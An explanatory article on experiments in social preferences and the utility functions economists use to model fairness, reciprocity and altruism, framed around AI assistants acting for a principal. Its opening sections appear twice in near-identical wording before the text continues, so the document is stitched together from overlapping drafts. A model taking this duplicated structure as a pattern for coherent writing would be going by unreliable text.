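# Modelling fairness, reciprocity and concern for others in AI assistants

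## What do people do when their choices affect others?

People have other-regarding preferences, which economists also call social preferences, when their choices depend partly on what happens to others. A traveller who tips in a restaurant she will never visit again probably has such a preference, and so does a seller who turns down a profitable deal because the buyer is being greedy. Since the early 1980s, experimenters have studied these preferences by having strangers play simple games for real money. The results cast doubt on an old assumption in economics that people care about little besides their own income. They are now also relevant to the design of AI assistants.

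An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary words and can act on them, for example by sending an email, booking a table or paying a bill. Most assistants now run on a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. The person or organisation an assistant acts for is its principal. Many of the tasks it carries out also affect other people. An assistant that books a holiday for four friends has to decide whose budget counts. If it sells a used bicycle, it helps to know whether its principal would press a student for the last £10. Flatmates who ask it to divide the rent may disagree about whether to split it equally, by income or by room size. An assistant that pursues only the best price for its principal will sometimes do things the principal would be ashamed of.

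Designers often treat such problems as value-guided decisions, in which the chooser assigns a value to each option and favours the one with the highest value. A utility function describes the chooser's preferences by giving higher numbers to preferred outcomes. If Anna would rather split £10 evenly with Ben than keep £8 of it, her utility function gives the even split the higher number, even though it leaves her with £3 less. A reward function is instead the numerical signal that designers use to shape a learning system. Training pushes the system to maximise this signal, but the system may pick up habits that its designers never meant to reward.

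### Five games for small sums

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives £10 and decides how much of it, if any, to give to a second player, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator would keep it all. In *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) pooled more than 20,000 such decisions and found that 64% of dictators gave something and that the average gift was about 28% of the money. A later reanalysis by Zhang and Ortmann upheld his results, except for one about games in which the dictator can also take money from the other player.

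Few players give the average amount. Gifts cluster at nothing and at half, as Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) point out in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*. When Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) ran the game in London with £10 for *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, 37% of dictators gave nothing and 25% gave exactly £5. The average also depends on which experiments are counted, and Fehr and Charness (2024) put the typical figure nearer 20% in *Social Preferences*.

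In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide the £10, and the responder either accepts or leaves both of them with nothing. A selfish responder would accept a penny, so a selfish proposer who knew this would offer a penny. But Levitt and List report in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (2007) that most offers fall between 25% and 50% of the sum, and that responders frequently refuse offers below 20%. The average offer is about 40%. Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled ultimatum experiments in 2004 and found that responders turned down about 16% of offers.

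Raising the stakes well above £10 can weaken this behaviour but does not eliminate it. When Slonim and Roth raised the stakes in Slovakia from 60 koruna to 1,500, about eight days' wages, responders became more willing to accept offers of less than half. But Fehr and Charness cite experiments with stakes of up to $10,000 in which people still gave up money for social reasons.

In the trust game, the first player, the trustor, has £10 and may send any part of it to the second, the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the trustor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. A selfish trustee would return nothing, so a selfish trustor who foresees this sends nothing, and together they miss out on up to £20. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) covers 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, trustors sent half of their money, and trustees returned 37% of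 what they had available. At those rates, a trustor who sends £5 gets back about £5.50 of the tripled £15, and so roughly breaks even.

In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) ran the game with 7,236 adults in representative samples from Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, trustors sent 60% and trustees returned 34% of the money available to them. Here that money included 10 units of the trustees' own, so a trustor who sent 6 units could expect around 9.5 back. The averages again combine very different choices. In the London experiment, 47% of trustees who faced a real trustor's transfer sent nothing back.

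In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets £6 if both cooperate and £3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets £9 and the cooperator gets £1. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end up with £3 each when they could have had £6. Many people still cooperate, even with an anonymous partner they will never meet again.

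A public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In the London version, four players each had £10 and chose how much to contribute to a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among them. Players got back only 50p of each pound they contributed, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. But if all four contributed everything, each would leave with £20. Levitt and List say people typically contribute about half of their starting money when they play once. In London, 21% of players contributed nothing and another 21% contributed everything.

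When the same group plays repeatedly, contributions fall, often to almost nothing by the last rounds. Experimenters can slow or reverse this decline by letting players pay to reduce the earnings of those who contributed little. Some players do punish, and as Fehr and Charness explain, their presence gives even selfish players a reason to contribute. If everyone were selfish, the option to punish should make no difference, since punishing costs money and brings none back in the final round. Third parties who watch a dictator treat somebody badly also often spend their own money to punish the dictator.

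In other games, the generosity almost disappears. When several responders compete for one proposer's offer, proposers offer far less and responders rarely refuse. A model that explains why people refuse £2 in the ultimatum game must also explain why they accept even less when a rival is willing to take the offer.

### Four motives

Such behaviour can come from at least four motives. Altruism is concern for another person's gain for its own sake. Fairness is concern for how the shares compare, with each other or with what each person deserves. Reciprocity is the willingness to reward kind treatment and punish unkind treatment, even when this leaves one worse off. Norm compliance is doing what one's group considers appropriate, whether or not one feels generous.

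A single choice rarely identifies the motive. A £5 gift in the dictator game fits altruism, fairness and norm compliance about equally well, though not reciprocity, since the recipient has done nothing to return. Refusing £2 in the ultimatum game could come from dislike of the unequal split or anger at the proposer, but not from altruism, because it costs the proposer £8. The proposer's motive is even harder to identify, because a selfish person who fears refusal will also offer a decent share. In London 37% of dictators gave nothing, but only 3% of ultimatum proposers offered nothing, so fear of refusal clearly explains part of what proposers offer. It does not seem to explain all of it, since Capraro and colleagues cite experiments in which proposers offered more than they believed they needed to.

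Kovacs and colleagues checked whether the trust game measures trust and reciprocity. Their participants also played a dictator game and, as a measure of reciprocity, stated how much they would pay into a public good at each level of contribution by others. A trustor's gift in the dictator game was the best single predictor of what they sent in the trust game, ahead of the return they expected. It accounted for 13% of the variation. Dictator giving was also the best predictor of what trustees sent back, ahead of the measure of reciprocity, and accounted for 10% of the variation. These are correlations and leave most of the variation unexplained, but they make it difficult to treat the amount sent as a clean measure of trust.

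People disagree about what fairness requires. Dictators keep more when they have earned the money, and they give more when the recipient has earned it. In a 2007 experiment by Cappelen and colleagues, participants invested money, and chance decided whether each investment doubled or quadrupled. Pairs then had to divide their joint proceeds. The researchers estimated that 43.5% of participants considered an equal split fair regardless of who had invested what. Another 38.1% thought shares should depend on the amounts invested but not on luck, and 18.4% thought each person should keep what their own investment had produced, including any gains from luck. Fehr and Charness therefore warn that a person who does not share may care a good deal about fairness but believe that sharing would be unfair in that case.

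Norms are the hardest of the four to isolate, because the experimenter does not control which norm participants bring to the game. Small changes in the wording of the instructions can change how much people give, even when every payoff stays the same. This is hard to explain if people care only about money, whether their own or somebody else's.

### Variation across people and cultures

Much of the early evidence came from university students, who are a poor guide to everyone else. Fehr and Charness compare studies that classify people by their choices between an equal split and various unequal ones. The share classified as selfish ranged from 29% to 58% in student samples and from 5% to 20% in broad population samples from Denmark, Germany and the United States. People who dislike inequality in either direction account for most of the gap. They made up 7% to 12% of the student samples and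 23% to 68% of the broad ones. Altruists, who value the other person's gain without minding having less themselves, were more common among students, averaging 37% compared with 19% in the broad samples.

In the broad samples, the same kind of test classified 23% of people in Denmark and 65% in Germany as inequality-averse. Either Danes and Germans differ a great deal or the classification is sensitive to how researchers run the test, and we can't tell which from the figures alone.

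The difference in giving between women and men is small by comparison. *Are Women More Generous Than Men?* (Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson, 2020) reanalysed 15,016 individual decisions from 53 studies of the dictator game and found that women gave 4 percentage points more than men.

Kovacs and colleagues found only modest differences in behaviour between their six rich countries, but Henrich and colleagues found very large ones when they took the games to 15 small-scale societies. The Lamalera, whale hunters in Indonesia with strong norms of sharing, made very generous ultimatum offers and seldom refused any. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, made low offers and often refused them. The Orma in Kenya recognised the public goods game as a version of *harambee*, the local custom of collecting money for a school or a road, and gave accordingly. Exposure to markets seems to matter too. The meta-analysis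 *Social preferences across different populations* describes field studies in which people with more experience of markets made higher offers in both the ultimatum and the dictator game.

### The dispute over laboratory evidence

These results may not predict what people do when no experimenter is present. Levitt and List argued in 2007 that laboratory games may well exaggerate generosity. Participants know that a researcher is watching and that the task has a moral side. They have volunteered, and the stakes are usually low. They also bring habits from ordinary life, where encounters tend to repeat, into a game meant to be played once.

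Their most striking evidence came from List's work with dealers in sports cards. In the laboratory, dealers who were paid more supplied better cards, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. When a buyer seemed unlikely to come back or unable to have the card's quality checked, paying more bought hardly any extra quality. The dealers' good conduct in the market depended heavily on concern for their reputation.

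Other evidence in the critique has held up less well. In a 1994 experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, 46% of dictators gave at least $3 out of $10 under ordinary conditions, but only 16% did so when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Fehr and Charness report later work suggesting that the elaborate secrecy made participants doubt that the recipient existed. Other experiments that hid choices from the experimenter found that doing so had only minor effects.

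Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez directly tested whether people's choices in the games were linked to their behaviour outside the laboratory. As the 363 participants left, a research assistant asked each of them to help carry some boxes, lend a phone, or give money to a charity or to the laboratory itself. Of 48 correlations between choices in the games and behaviour outside, one was statistically significant, fewer than would be expected by chance. The result is sobering, but I don't think it proves that no link exists.

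## What do people do when their choices affect others?

Other-regarding preferences, which economists also call social preferences, are dispositions to choose partly based on what happens to other people. A traveller who tips in a restaurant she will never visit again probably has such preferences, as does a seller who turns down a profitable deal because the buyer is being greedy. Since the early 1980s, experimenters have studied these preferences by having strangers play very simple games for real money. The results challenged an old assumption in economics that people care about little besides their own income.

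An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary words and can act on them, for example by sending an email, booking a table or paying a bill. Most assistants now run on a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. The person or organisation an assistant acts for is its principal. Many of an assistant's tasks also affect other people. An assistant that books a holiday for four friends has to decide whose budget counts. If it sells a used bicycle, it should ideally know whether its principal would press a student for the last £10. Flatmates who ask it to divide the rent may disagree about whether to split it equally, by income or by room size. An assistant that pursues only the best price for its principal will sometimes do things the principal would be ashamed of.

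Designers often treat such problems as value-guided decisions, in which the chooser assigns a value to each option and favours the one with the higher value. A utility function represents the chooser's preferences by giving preferred outcomes higher numbers. If Anna would rather split £10 evenly with Ben than keep £8 of it, her utility function gives the even split the higher number, even though it leaves her £3 poorer. A reward function is a tool for shaping a learning system rather than a description of what a chooser prefers. It provides the numerical signal that training pushes the system to maximise, and the system may pick up habits that its designers never meant to reward.

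### Five games for small sums

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives £10 and decides how much of it, if any, to give to a second player, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator would keep all of it. In *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) pooled more than 20,000 such decisions and found that 64% of dictators gave something and that the average gift was about 28% of the money. A later reanalysis by Zhang and Ortmann upheld his results, except for one about games in which the dictator can also take money from the other player.

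Few players in the dictator game give the average amount. Gifts cluster at nothing and at half the money, as Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) point out in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*. When Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) ran the game in London with £10, in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, 37% of dictators gave nothing and 25% gave exactly £5. The average also depends on which experiments are included. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, put the typical gift closer to 20%.

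In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide the £10, and the responder either accepts or leaves both of them with nothing. A selfish responder would accept a penny, so a selfish proposer who knew this would offer a penny. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) reports that most offers fall between 25% and 50% of the sum, and that responders frequently refuse offers below 20%. The average offer is about 40%. Oosterbeek and colleagues (2004) pooled ultimatum experiments and found that responders rejected about 16% of offers.

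People still give up money for social reasons when the stakes are much larger than £10, though they may be less willing to. When Slonim and Roth raised the stakes in Slovakia from 60 koruna to 1,500, about eight days' wages, responders became more willing to accept offers of less than half. But Fehr and Charness cite experiments with stakes of up to $10,000 in which people still gave up money for these reasons.

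In the trust game, the first player, the trustor, has £10 and may send any part of it to the second, the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the trustor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. A selfish trustee would return nothing, so a selfish trustor who foresees this sends nothing, and they miss out on up to £20 from the experimenter. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, trustors sent half of their money and trustees returned 37% of what they had available. At those rates trustors roughly break even, since the £5 they send becomes £15 and about £5.50 of that comes back.

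Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, played the game with 7,236 adults in representative samples from Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, trustors sent 60% of their money and trustees returned 34% of the money available to them, which here included 10 units of their own. A trustor who sent 6 units could therefore expect around 9.5 back. Again, the averages hide a split, with close to half of the trustees who received a tripled £5 in the London experiment sending nothing back.

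In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets £6 if both cooperate and £3 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets £9 and the cooperator gets £1. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end up with £3 each when they could have had £6. Many people still cooperate, even with an anonymous partner they will never meet again.

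A public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In the London version, four players each had £10 and chose how much to pay into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Each pound paid in returned only 50p to its contributor, so a selfish player would pay nothing. Yet if all four paid in everything, each would leave with £20. Levitt and List report that people who play once typically contribute about half their endowment. In London, 21% of players contributed nothing and another 21% contributed all they had.

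If the same group plays repeatedly, contributions fall, often to almost nothing by the last rounds. Experimenters can slow or reverse this decline by letting players pay to reduce the earnings of those who contributed little. This option would change nothing if all players were purely selfish, since punishing in the last round costs money and brings none back. But some players do punish, and as Fehr and Charness explain, their presence gives even selfish players a reason to contribute. Third parties who watch a dictator treat somebody badly also often spend their own money to punish the dictator.

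Generosity almost disappears in some games. When several responders compete for one proposer's offer, proposers offer much less and responders rarely refuse. A model that explains why people refuse £2 in the ultimatum game must also explain why they accept such offers when a rival would take them.

### Four motives

Such behaviour can have at least four motives. Altruism is concern for another person's gain for its own sake. Fairness is concern for how the shares compare, with each other or with what each person deserves. Reciprocity is the willingness to reward kind treatment and punish unkind treatment, even when this leaves one worse off. Norm compliance is doing what one's group regards as appropriate, whether or not one feels generous.

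A single choice rarely identifies the motive. A £5 gift in the dictator game fits altruism, fairness and norm compliance about equally well, but not reciprocity, since the recipient has done nothing to reciprocate. Refusing £2 in the ultimatum game could reflect dislike of the unequal split or anger at the proposer, but not altruism, because it costs the proposer £8. The proposer's offer is even harder to interpret, because a selfish person who fears refusal will also offer a decent share. In London, 37% of dictators gave nothing but only 3% of ultimatum proposers offered nothing, so fear of refusal clearly explains some of the proposers' generosity. It does not seem to explain all of it, since Capraro and colleagues cite experiments in which proposers offered more than they believed they needed to.

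Kovacs and colleagues tested whether the trust game measures trust and reciprocity. Their participants also played a dictator game and, as a measure of reciprocity, stated how much they would pay into a public good at each level of contribution by others. The amount trustors gave in the dictator game was the best single predictor of how much they sent in the trust game, ahead of the return they expected, and accounted for 13% of the variation. Dictator giving was also the best predictor of how much trustees sent back, ahead of the measure of reciprocity, and accounted for 10% of the variation. These are correlations and leave most of the variation unexplained, but they make it hard to treat the amount sent as a measure of trust alone.

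People disagree about what fairness requires. Dictators keep more when they have earned the money, and they respect what the recipient has earned. In a 2007 experiment by Cappelen and colleagues, participants invested money, and chance decided whether each investment doubled or quadrupled. Pairs then divided their joint proceeds. The researchers estimated that 43.5% of participants considered an equal split fair regardless of who had invested what. Another 38.1% thought shares should follow the amounts invested, regardless of luck, and 18.4% thought each person should keep what their own investment had produced, luck included. Fehr and Charness therefore warn that a person who does not share may care a good deal about fairness but believe that sharing would be unfair in this case.

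Norms are the hardest of the four to identify, because the experimenter does not control which norm a participant applies to the game. Small changes in the wording of the instructions can change how much people give even when every payoff stays the same, which is hard to explain if people care only about how much money they and others receive.

### Variation across people and cultures

Much of the early evidence came from university students, who are not representative of the wider population. Fehr and Charness compare studies that classify people by their choices between an equal split and various unequal ones. Between 29% and 58% of students were selfish by this measure, compared with 5% to 20% of people in broad population samples from Denmark, Germany and the United States. The gap comes mostly from people who dislike inequality in either direction, who made up 7% to 12% of the student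 samples and 23% to 68% of the broad ones. Altruists, who value the other person's gain even when they have less themselves, were more common among students, averaging 37% against 19% in the broad samples.

The same kind of test put the share of inequality-averse people at 23% in Denmark and about 65% in Germany. Either Danes and Germans differ a great deal or the classification is sensitive to details of how researchers run the test, and we can't tell which from these figures alone.

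Differences between women and men are small. Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2020), in *Are Women More Generous Than Men?*, reanalysed 15,016 decisions from 53 studies of the dictator game and found that women gave 4 percentage points more than men.

Kovacs and colleagues found only modest differences between the six rich countries they studied, but Henrich and colleagues found enormous ones when they took the games to 15 small-scale societies. The Lamalera, whale hunters in Indonesia with strong norms of sharing, made very generous ultimatum offers and seldom refused any. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, made low offers and often refused them. The Orma in Kenya recognised the public goods game as a version of *harambee*, the local custom of collecting money for a school or a road, and gave accordingly. Exposure to markets also seems to matter. The meta-analysis *Social preferences across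 different populations* describes field studies in which people with more exposure to markets made higher offers in both the ultimatum and the dictator game.

### The dispute over laboratory evidence

These results may not predict what people do when no experimenter is present. Levitt and List argued in 2007 that laboratory games may well exaggerate generosity. Participants know that a researcher is watching and that the task has a moral side. They have volunteered, the stakes are usually low, and they play the game only once but bring to it habits from ordinary life, where encounters tend to repeat.

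Their most striking evidence came from List's work with sports card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers who received a higher price supplied a better card, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. When a buyer seemed unable to verify the card's quality, or unlikely to come back, dealers supplied hardly any extra quality for a higher price. Their good conduct in the market depended a lot on concern for their reputation.

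Later work has weakened other evidence in the critique. In a 1994 experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, 46% of dictators gave at least $3 out of $10 under ordinary conditions, but only 16% did so when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Fehr and Charness report later work suggesting that the elaborate secrecy made participants doubt that the recipient was a real person. Other experiments found that hiding choices from the experimenter had only minor effects.

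Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested whether people's choices in the games predict their behaviour outside the laboratory. As the 363 participants left, a research assistant asked them to help carry some boxes, lend a phone, or give money to a charity or to the laboratory itself. Only one of 48 correlations between choices in the games and behaviour outside was statistically significant, which is no more than chance would produce. This doesn't rule out a link. Each situation involved only 44 to 73 people, and only about half of those had played certain roles, so the study could easily have missed modest correlations. About one participant in seven also refused an even £5 split in an ultimatum game, which is hard to attribute to any of the four motives and suggests that some answers were careless. Of the 26 earlier comparisons that the two researchers sort by result, seven found clear correlations,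 five found none and 14 were mixed, and they suspect that journals prefer positive results.

Defenders of laboratory experiments answered that field experiments have the same weakness, since what card dealers do at one show need not hold for nurses or landlords. In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, a reply to the economist Colin Camerer, Al-Ubaydli and List concluded that nobody could say much about whether laboratory results generally hold in the field until more field experiments linked the two settings. Such evidence now exists on some questions. For example, Fehr and Charness find that laboratory and field results agree on how unequal wages affect morale at work.

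List himself has since warned against taking the critique too far. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) argues that laboratory and field experiments measure different quantities, and that economists are wrong to treat them as rival estimates of the same one. His example is a dictator game in which giving rises steeply as its price falls. He says the result is informative about something, but a government may not be able to use it to predict the effect of a tax break on donations. For the same reason, a designer cannot use Engel's 28% to work out how much a particular user would concede over a shared bill.

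## How is concern for other people's payoffs written as a utility function?

Economists call a model outcome-based when utility depends only on who receives what payoff, and not on how the payoffs came about, what anyone intended or how the experimenter worded the options. In such models, the chooser may care about other people's money, the gap between their money and hers, her share of the total, or the payoff of whoever has least.

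### A weighted sum

Let x be the chooser's own payoff and y the other person's. The plainest outcome-based model is

U = x + wy

where U is utility and w is the weight on the other person's payoff. With several other people, y is their combined payoff. Somebody with w = 0 is selfish. Somebody with w = 0.5 values a pound for a stranger as much as 50p for herself, and somebody with a negative w is spiteful and will pay to make others poorer. Psychologists use the same form to measure what they call social value orientation, and they describe people as competitive, individualistic or prosocial according to the weight.

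The weighted sum works well when helping others costs little. In the London public goods game, each pound a player contributed cost her 50p and brought the three others 50p each, so anyone with w above one third should contribute everything. In the dictator game, giving a pound costs a pound, so a dictator should keep all the money if w is below 1 and give it all away if w is above 1. People in the dictator's role often give half, which the formula allows only when w is exactly 1, which makes every division equally good.

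Refusals are even harder to explain. A responder who turns down £2 out of £10 must have w below −0.25, because 2 + 8w has to be negative. Capraro and colleagues describe how the economist David Levine used refusal rates to work out how common spite would have to be. Proposers from a population that spiteful should have made substantially larger offers than real proposers did, because they would be facing responders from the same population. Levine therefore let w depend on how altruistic the other player is, which is a step towards reciprocity.

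### Envy and guilt

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed that people care about the gap between payoffs. For two people, their utility function is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The term max(y − x, 0) is the amount by which the chooser is behind, and max(x − y, 0) is the amount by which she is ahead. Each term is zero when it does not apply. Alpha (α) is the weight on being behind, often called envy, and beta (β) is the weight on being ahead, often called guilt. If Anna has £2, Ben has £8 and her α is 0.5, her utility is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. If they swap payoffs and her β is 0.25, it is 8 − 0.25 × 6 = 6.5.

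The model assumes that β is never larger than α, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead by the same amount. It also restricts β to between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a person who is ahead doesn't mind whether she keeps a pound or gives it to the poorer player. At β = 1, she would be willing to burn a pound just to reduce her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt considered very implausible. They believed that some people enjoy being ahead and so have a negative β, but left them out because they hardly affect the results of the games they studied. The model sets no upper limit on α. Someone with α = 4 who is behind will give up £1 to reduce the other player's payoff by £1.25.

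For a group of n people, the chooser compares herself with each of the others:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − (αᵢ / (n − 1)) · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − (βᵢ / (n − 1)) · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here i is the chooser, j stands for each other person in turn, and Σ sums over all of them. Dividing by n − 1 stops inequality from weighing more heavily just because the group is larger. The chooser minds only gaps that involve her, so if Anna is the chooser, a gap between Ben and Carl does not bother her in itself.

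The formula also needs a reference group and a standard of fairness. In the laboratory, strangers receive their roles at random, so it is natural to assume that they compare themselves with the other players and regard equal payoffs as fair. Outside the laboratory, the modeller has to choose both. Flatmates dividing the rent might compare what each pays or what each has left at the end of the month, and the same α and β can lead to different splits depending on which comparison is used.

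### Dividing 10 units

Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game offers s out of 10 units, and s is less than 5. If the responder accepts, she has s and the proposer has 10 − s, so she is behind by 10 − 2s. Her utility from accepting is

U = s − α(10 − 2s)

If she refuses, both get nothing and her utility is zero. She therefore accepts when s − α(10 − 2s) is at least zero. Collecting the terms in s gives s(1 + 2α) ≥ 10α, so the lowest offer she accepts is

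s = 10α / (1 + 2α)

The threshold is 2 units with α = 1/3 and about 3.3 with α = 1. As α grows, the threshold approaches 5 but never reaches it, so even the most envious responder accepts an equal split. She also accepts any offer above half, because guilt with β below 1 never cancels the whole gain. The model therefore cannot explain the London participants who refused an even split.

A dictator who gives g units, up to 5, keeps 10 − g and is ahead by 10 − 2g. Her utility is

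U = (10 − g) − β(10 − 2g) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g

Each unit she gives changes her utility by 2β − 1. If β is above one half, this is positive, so she gives until the split is equal. She stops there because any further gift would cost her money and leave her with less than the recipient. If β is below one half, giving lowers her utility, so she gives nothing. With β = 0.6, her utility is 4 if she gives nothing, 4.4 if she gives 2 and 5 if she gives half. With β = 0.4, the same gifts yield 6, 5.6 and 5.

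### Gifts between nothing and half

In a 1994 dictator-game experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 20% of dictators gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt accept that such data clearly refute the prediction that dictators give either nothing or half. Modellers have three ways to account for the intermediate amounts, and most use more than one.

Modellers can assume that people differ. If some dictators have a β above one half and others below it, gifts will cluster at half and at nothing, as they do in many experiments. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40% of people have β = 0.6, 30% have β = 0.25 and 30% have β = 0. For envy, they assumed that 30% have α = 0, 30% have α = 0.5, 30% have α = 1 and 10% have α = 4. Fehr and Schmidt chose these figures by hand to match ultimatum data. A mixture of types explains the two peaks, but it can't explain a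 gift of 3 units.

A curved utility function can explain why a dictator gives away 3 of her 10 units. Suppose her loss from being ahead grows with the square of the gap between her payoff x and the other player's payoff y, so that U = x − (x − y)²/16. Her utility is 3.75 if she keeps everything, 6 if she gives 3 and 5 if she gives half, and 3 is her best gift. Fehr and Schmidt suggested this kind of change to their model and argued that it preserves their main results for other games. But however strong her guilt, a dictator with a squared penalty always keeps more than half, because a very small advantage causes almost no guilt. The function therefore can't explain the peak in gifts at exactly 5.

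A similar utility function allows for different views of what is fair. Capraro and colleagues describe the version by Cappelen and colleagues, who ran the investment experiment on views of fairness: U = cx − (d/2)(x − p)². Here x is the payoff the chooser keeps, p is the payoff she considers her fair share, c is the weight on money and d is the weight on fairness. Her utility is highest when she keeps p + c/d. If c/d is 2, she keeps 7 units when she thinks 5 are fair, and 8 when she thinks 6 are fair because she invested more.

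Modellers can also add noise by assuming that people usually pick the option with the highest utility but sometimes choose another, especially when the two have similar utilities. A dictator with β = 0.45 loses only 0.1 units of utility for each unit she gives, so small errors would spread her gifts widely. Noise alone would not make her give half often, because that gives her the lowest utility of any gift from 0 to 5.

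### Shares, totals and the person with least

In *ERC*, Bolton and Ockenfels (2000) make a person's utility depend on her own payoff and her relative standing, measured by her share of all the money. For a given share, she prefers more money. For a given payoff, she prefers a share of exactly 1/n, where n is the number of people, and her utility falls ever more steeply as her share moves away from that point. One of many functions with these properties, for two people, is U = x − 25(share − ½)², where x is her payoff. With this function, a dictator who alone decides how to split 10 units keeps 7.

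If Anna cares only about her own payoff and her share of the total, she is indifferent to how the others divide the rest. When she has £10, she is equally happy whether Ben and Carl have £10 each or £19 and £1, because she has a third of the money either way. Under the envy-and-guilt formula, she would prefer equal payoffs. Engelmann and Strobel compare this to tax policy in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004). A middle class with envy and guilt would tax the rich to help the poor, while one that cared only about its own payoff and share would not.

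Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), used a more general form. Leaving aside their term for reciprocity, the two-person version is

U = (1 − ρ)x + ρy when the chooser is ahead

U = (1 − σ)x + σy when she is behind

Rho (ρ) is the weight a person puts on the other's payoff when she is ahead, and sigma (σ) is the weight when she is behind. Several other models are special cases of this one. Setting ρ = β and σ = −α gives the envy-and-guilt formula, and setting ρ = σ gives a weighted sum. The models therefore differ mainly in the sign of σ. A person who is behind wants the richer person to have less if σ is negative, but is still glad when the richer person gains if σ is positive.

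In larger groups, the model combines the chooser's own payoff, the total and the lowest payoff:

U = (1 − λ)x + λ[δ · lowest payoff + (1 − δ) · total payoff]

Lambda (λ) measures how much a person cares about the group compared with themselves, and delta (δ) measures how much of that concern goes to whoever has the least. Economists call the wish to raise the lowest payoff a maximin preference, and they often describe an outcome with a larger total payoff as more efficient.

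Charness and Rabin concluded from their experiments that people care more about raising payoffs, especially low ones, than about reducing differences. Capraro and colleagues report that a model with positive values of both ρ and σ could explain 97% of choices, compared with 75% for inequity aversion, 68% for pure self-interest and 60% for competitiveness. These figures somewhat overstate the first model's advantage, because its weights can range from almost zero to one. It therefore allows nearly any choice that isn't spiteful, whereas self-interest makes a single prediction each time.

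Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked whether altruistic choices are as consistent as choices between ordinary goods, and so whether a standard utility function can describe them. They used the constant-elasticity form:

U = (a · x^r + (1 − a) · y^r)^(1/r)

Here a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the chooser's own payoff, and r, which is at most 1, measures how readily she trades one person's payoff for the other's. At r = 1 she cares about a weighted total of the two payoffs. As r becomes very negative, she cares only about the smaller one, a preference economists name after the philosopher John Rawls. The form is called constant elasticity of substitution because a 1% rise in the price of giving always changes the ratio of the two payoffs by the same percentage.

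Andreoni and Miller varied how much the recipient got for each token the dictator gave away. Sometimes a token became four, and sometimes the recipient got less than the dictator gave up. About 23% of dictators were perfectly selfish, 14% equalised payoffs and 6% gave only when the recipient gained more than the dictator lost. Andreoni and Miller fitted the formula to the rest and found three groups, two of which show how r affects giving. Dictators in the group with r = −0.35 would give 3.8 of 10 tokens if the recipient got one for each, but only 3.0 if the recipient got four, since a smaller gift would do more to even out the payoffs. In the group with r = 0.67, the same change would raise the gift from 2.8 tokens to 8.7.

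The constant-elasticity form handles changes in price better than the other formulas, but it can't explain refusals in the ultimatum game. Utility always rises when either person gets more, so nobody with this utility function would refuse an offer and leave both players with nothing.

### Equality against the total

The models differ most clearly when a larger total comes with a larger gap. Suppose Anna gets £5 either way and can choose whether Ben gets £5 or £12. Self-interest gives her no reason to prefer either option. The table shows her utility with typical weights. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

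| Model | £5 each | £5 for Anna, £12 for Ben | Anna's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.0 | Larger total |
| Envy and guilt, α = 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | Equal split |
| Own payoff and share, as above | 5.0 | 3.9 | Equal split |
| Charness and Rabin, σ = 0.2 | 5.0 | 6.4 | Larger total |
| Constant elasticity, a = 0.58, r = 0.67 | 5.0 | 7.7 | Larger total |

Engelmann and Strobel asked 586 people in introductory economics courses in Berlin to each choose among three ways to divide money between three people. Participants knew that their choice would count only if the experimenters later assigned them the role of person 2. In most versions, person 2's payoff was the same in all three divisions.

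In one version, person 2 got 8 marks whichever option they chose, and the other two got 16 and 5, 13 and 3, or 10 and 1. The envy-and-guilt model predicts 10 and 1, because the smaller gap to the richest person outweighs the larger gap to the poorest. The share model predicts 13 and 3, which gives person 2 exactly a third of the total. But 70% of participants chose 16 and 5, the best option for both of the others, and only 3% chose 10 and 1. An assistant that maximised the envy-and-guilt function on behalf of person 2 would leave the other two with 10 fewer marks between them than if it had chosen 16 and 5, while person 2 would still get 8.

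The result held even when generosity cost person 2 money. In a variant, person 2 got 7 marks with the most generous division and 9 with the least generous, so a selfish person would have picked the least generous. Only 10% did, while 77% gave up 2 marks to choose the most generous.

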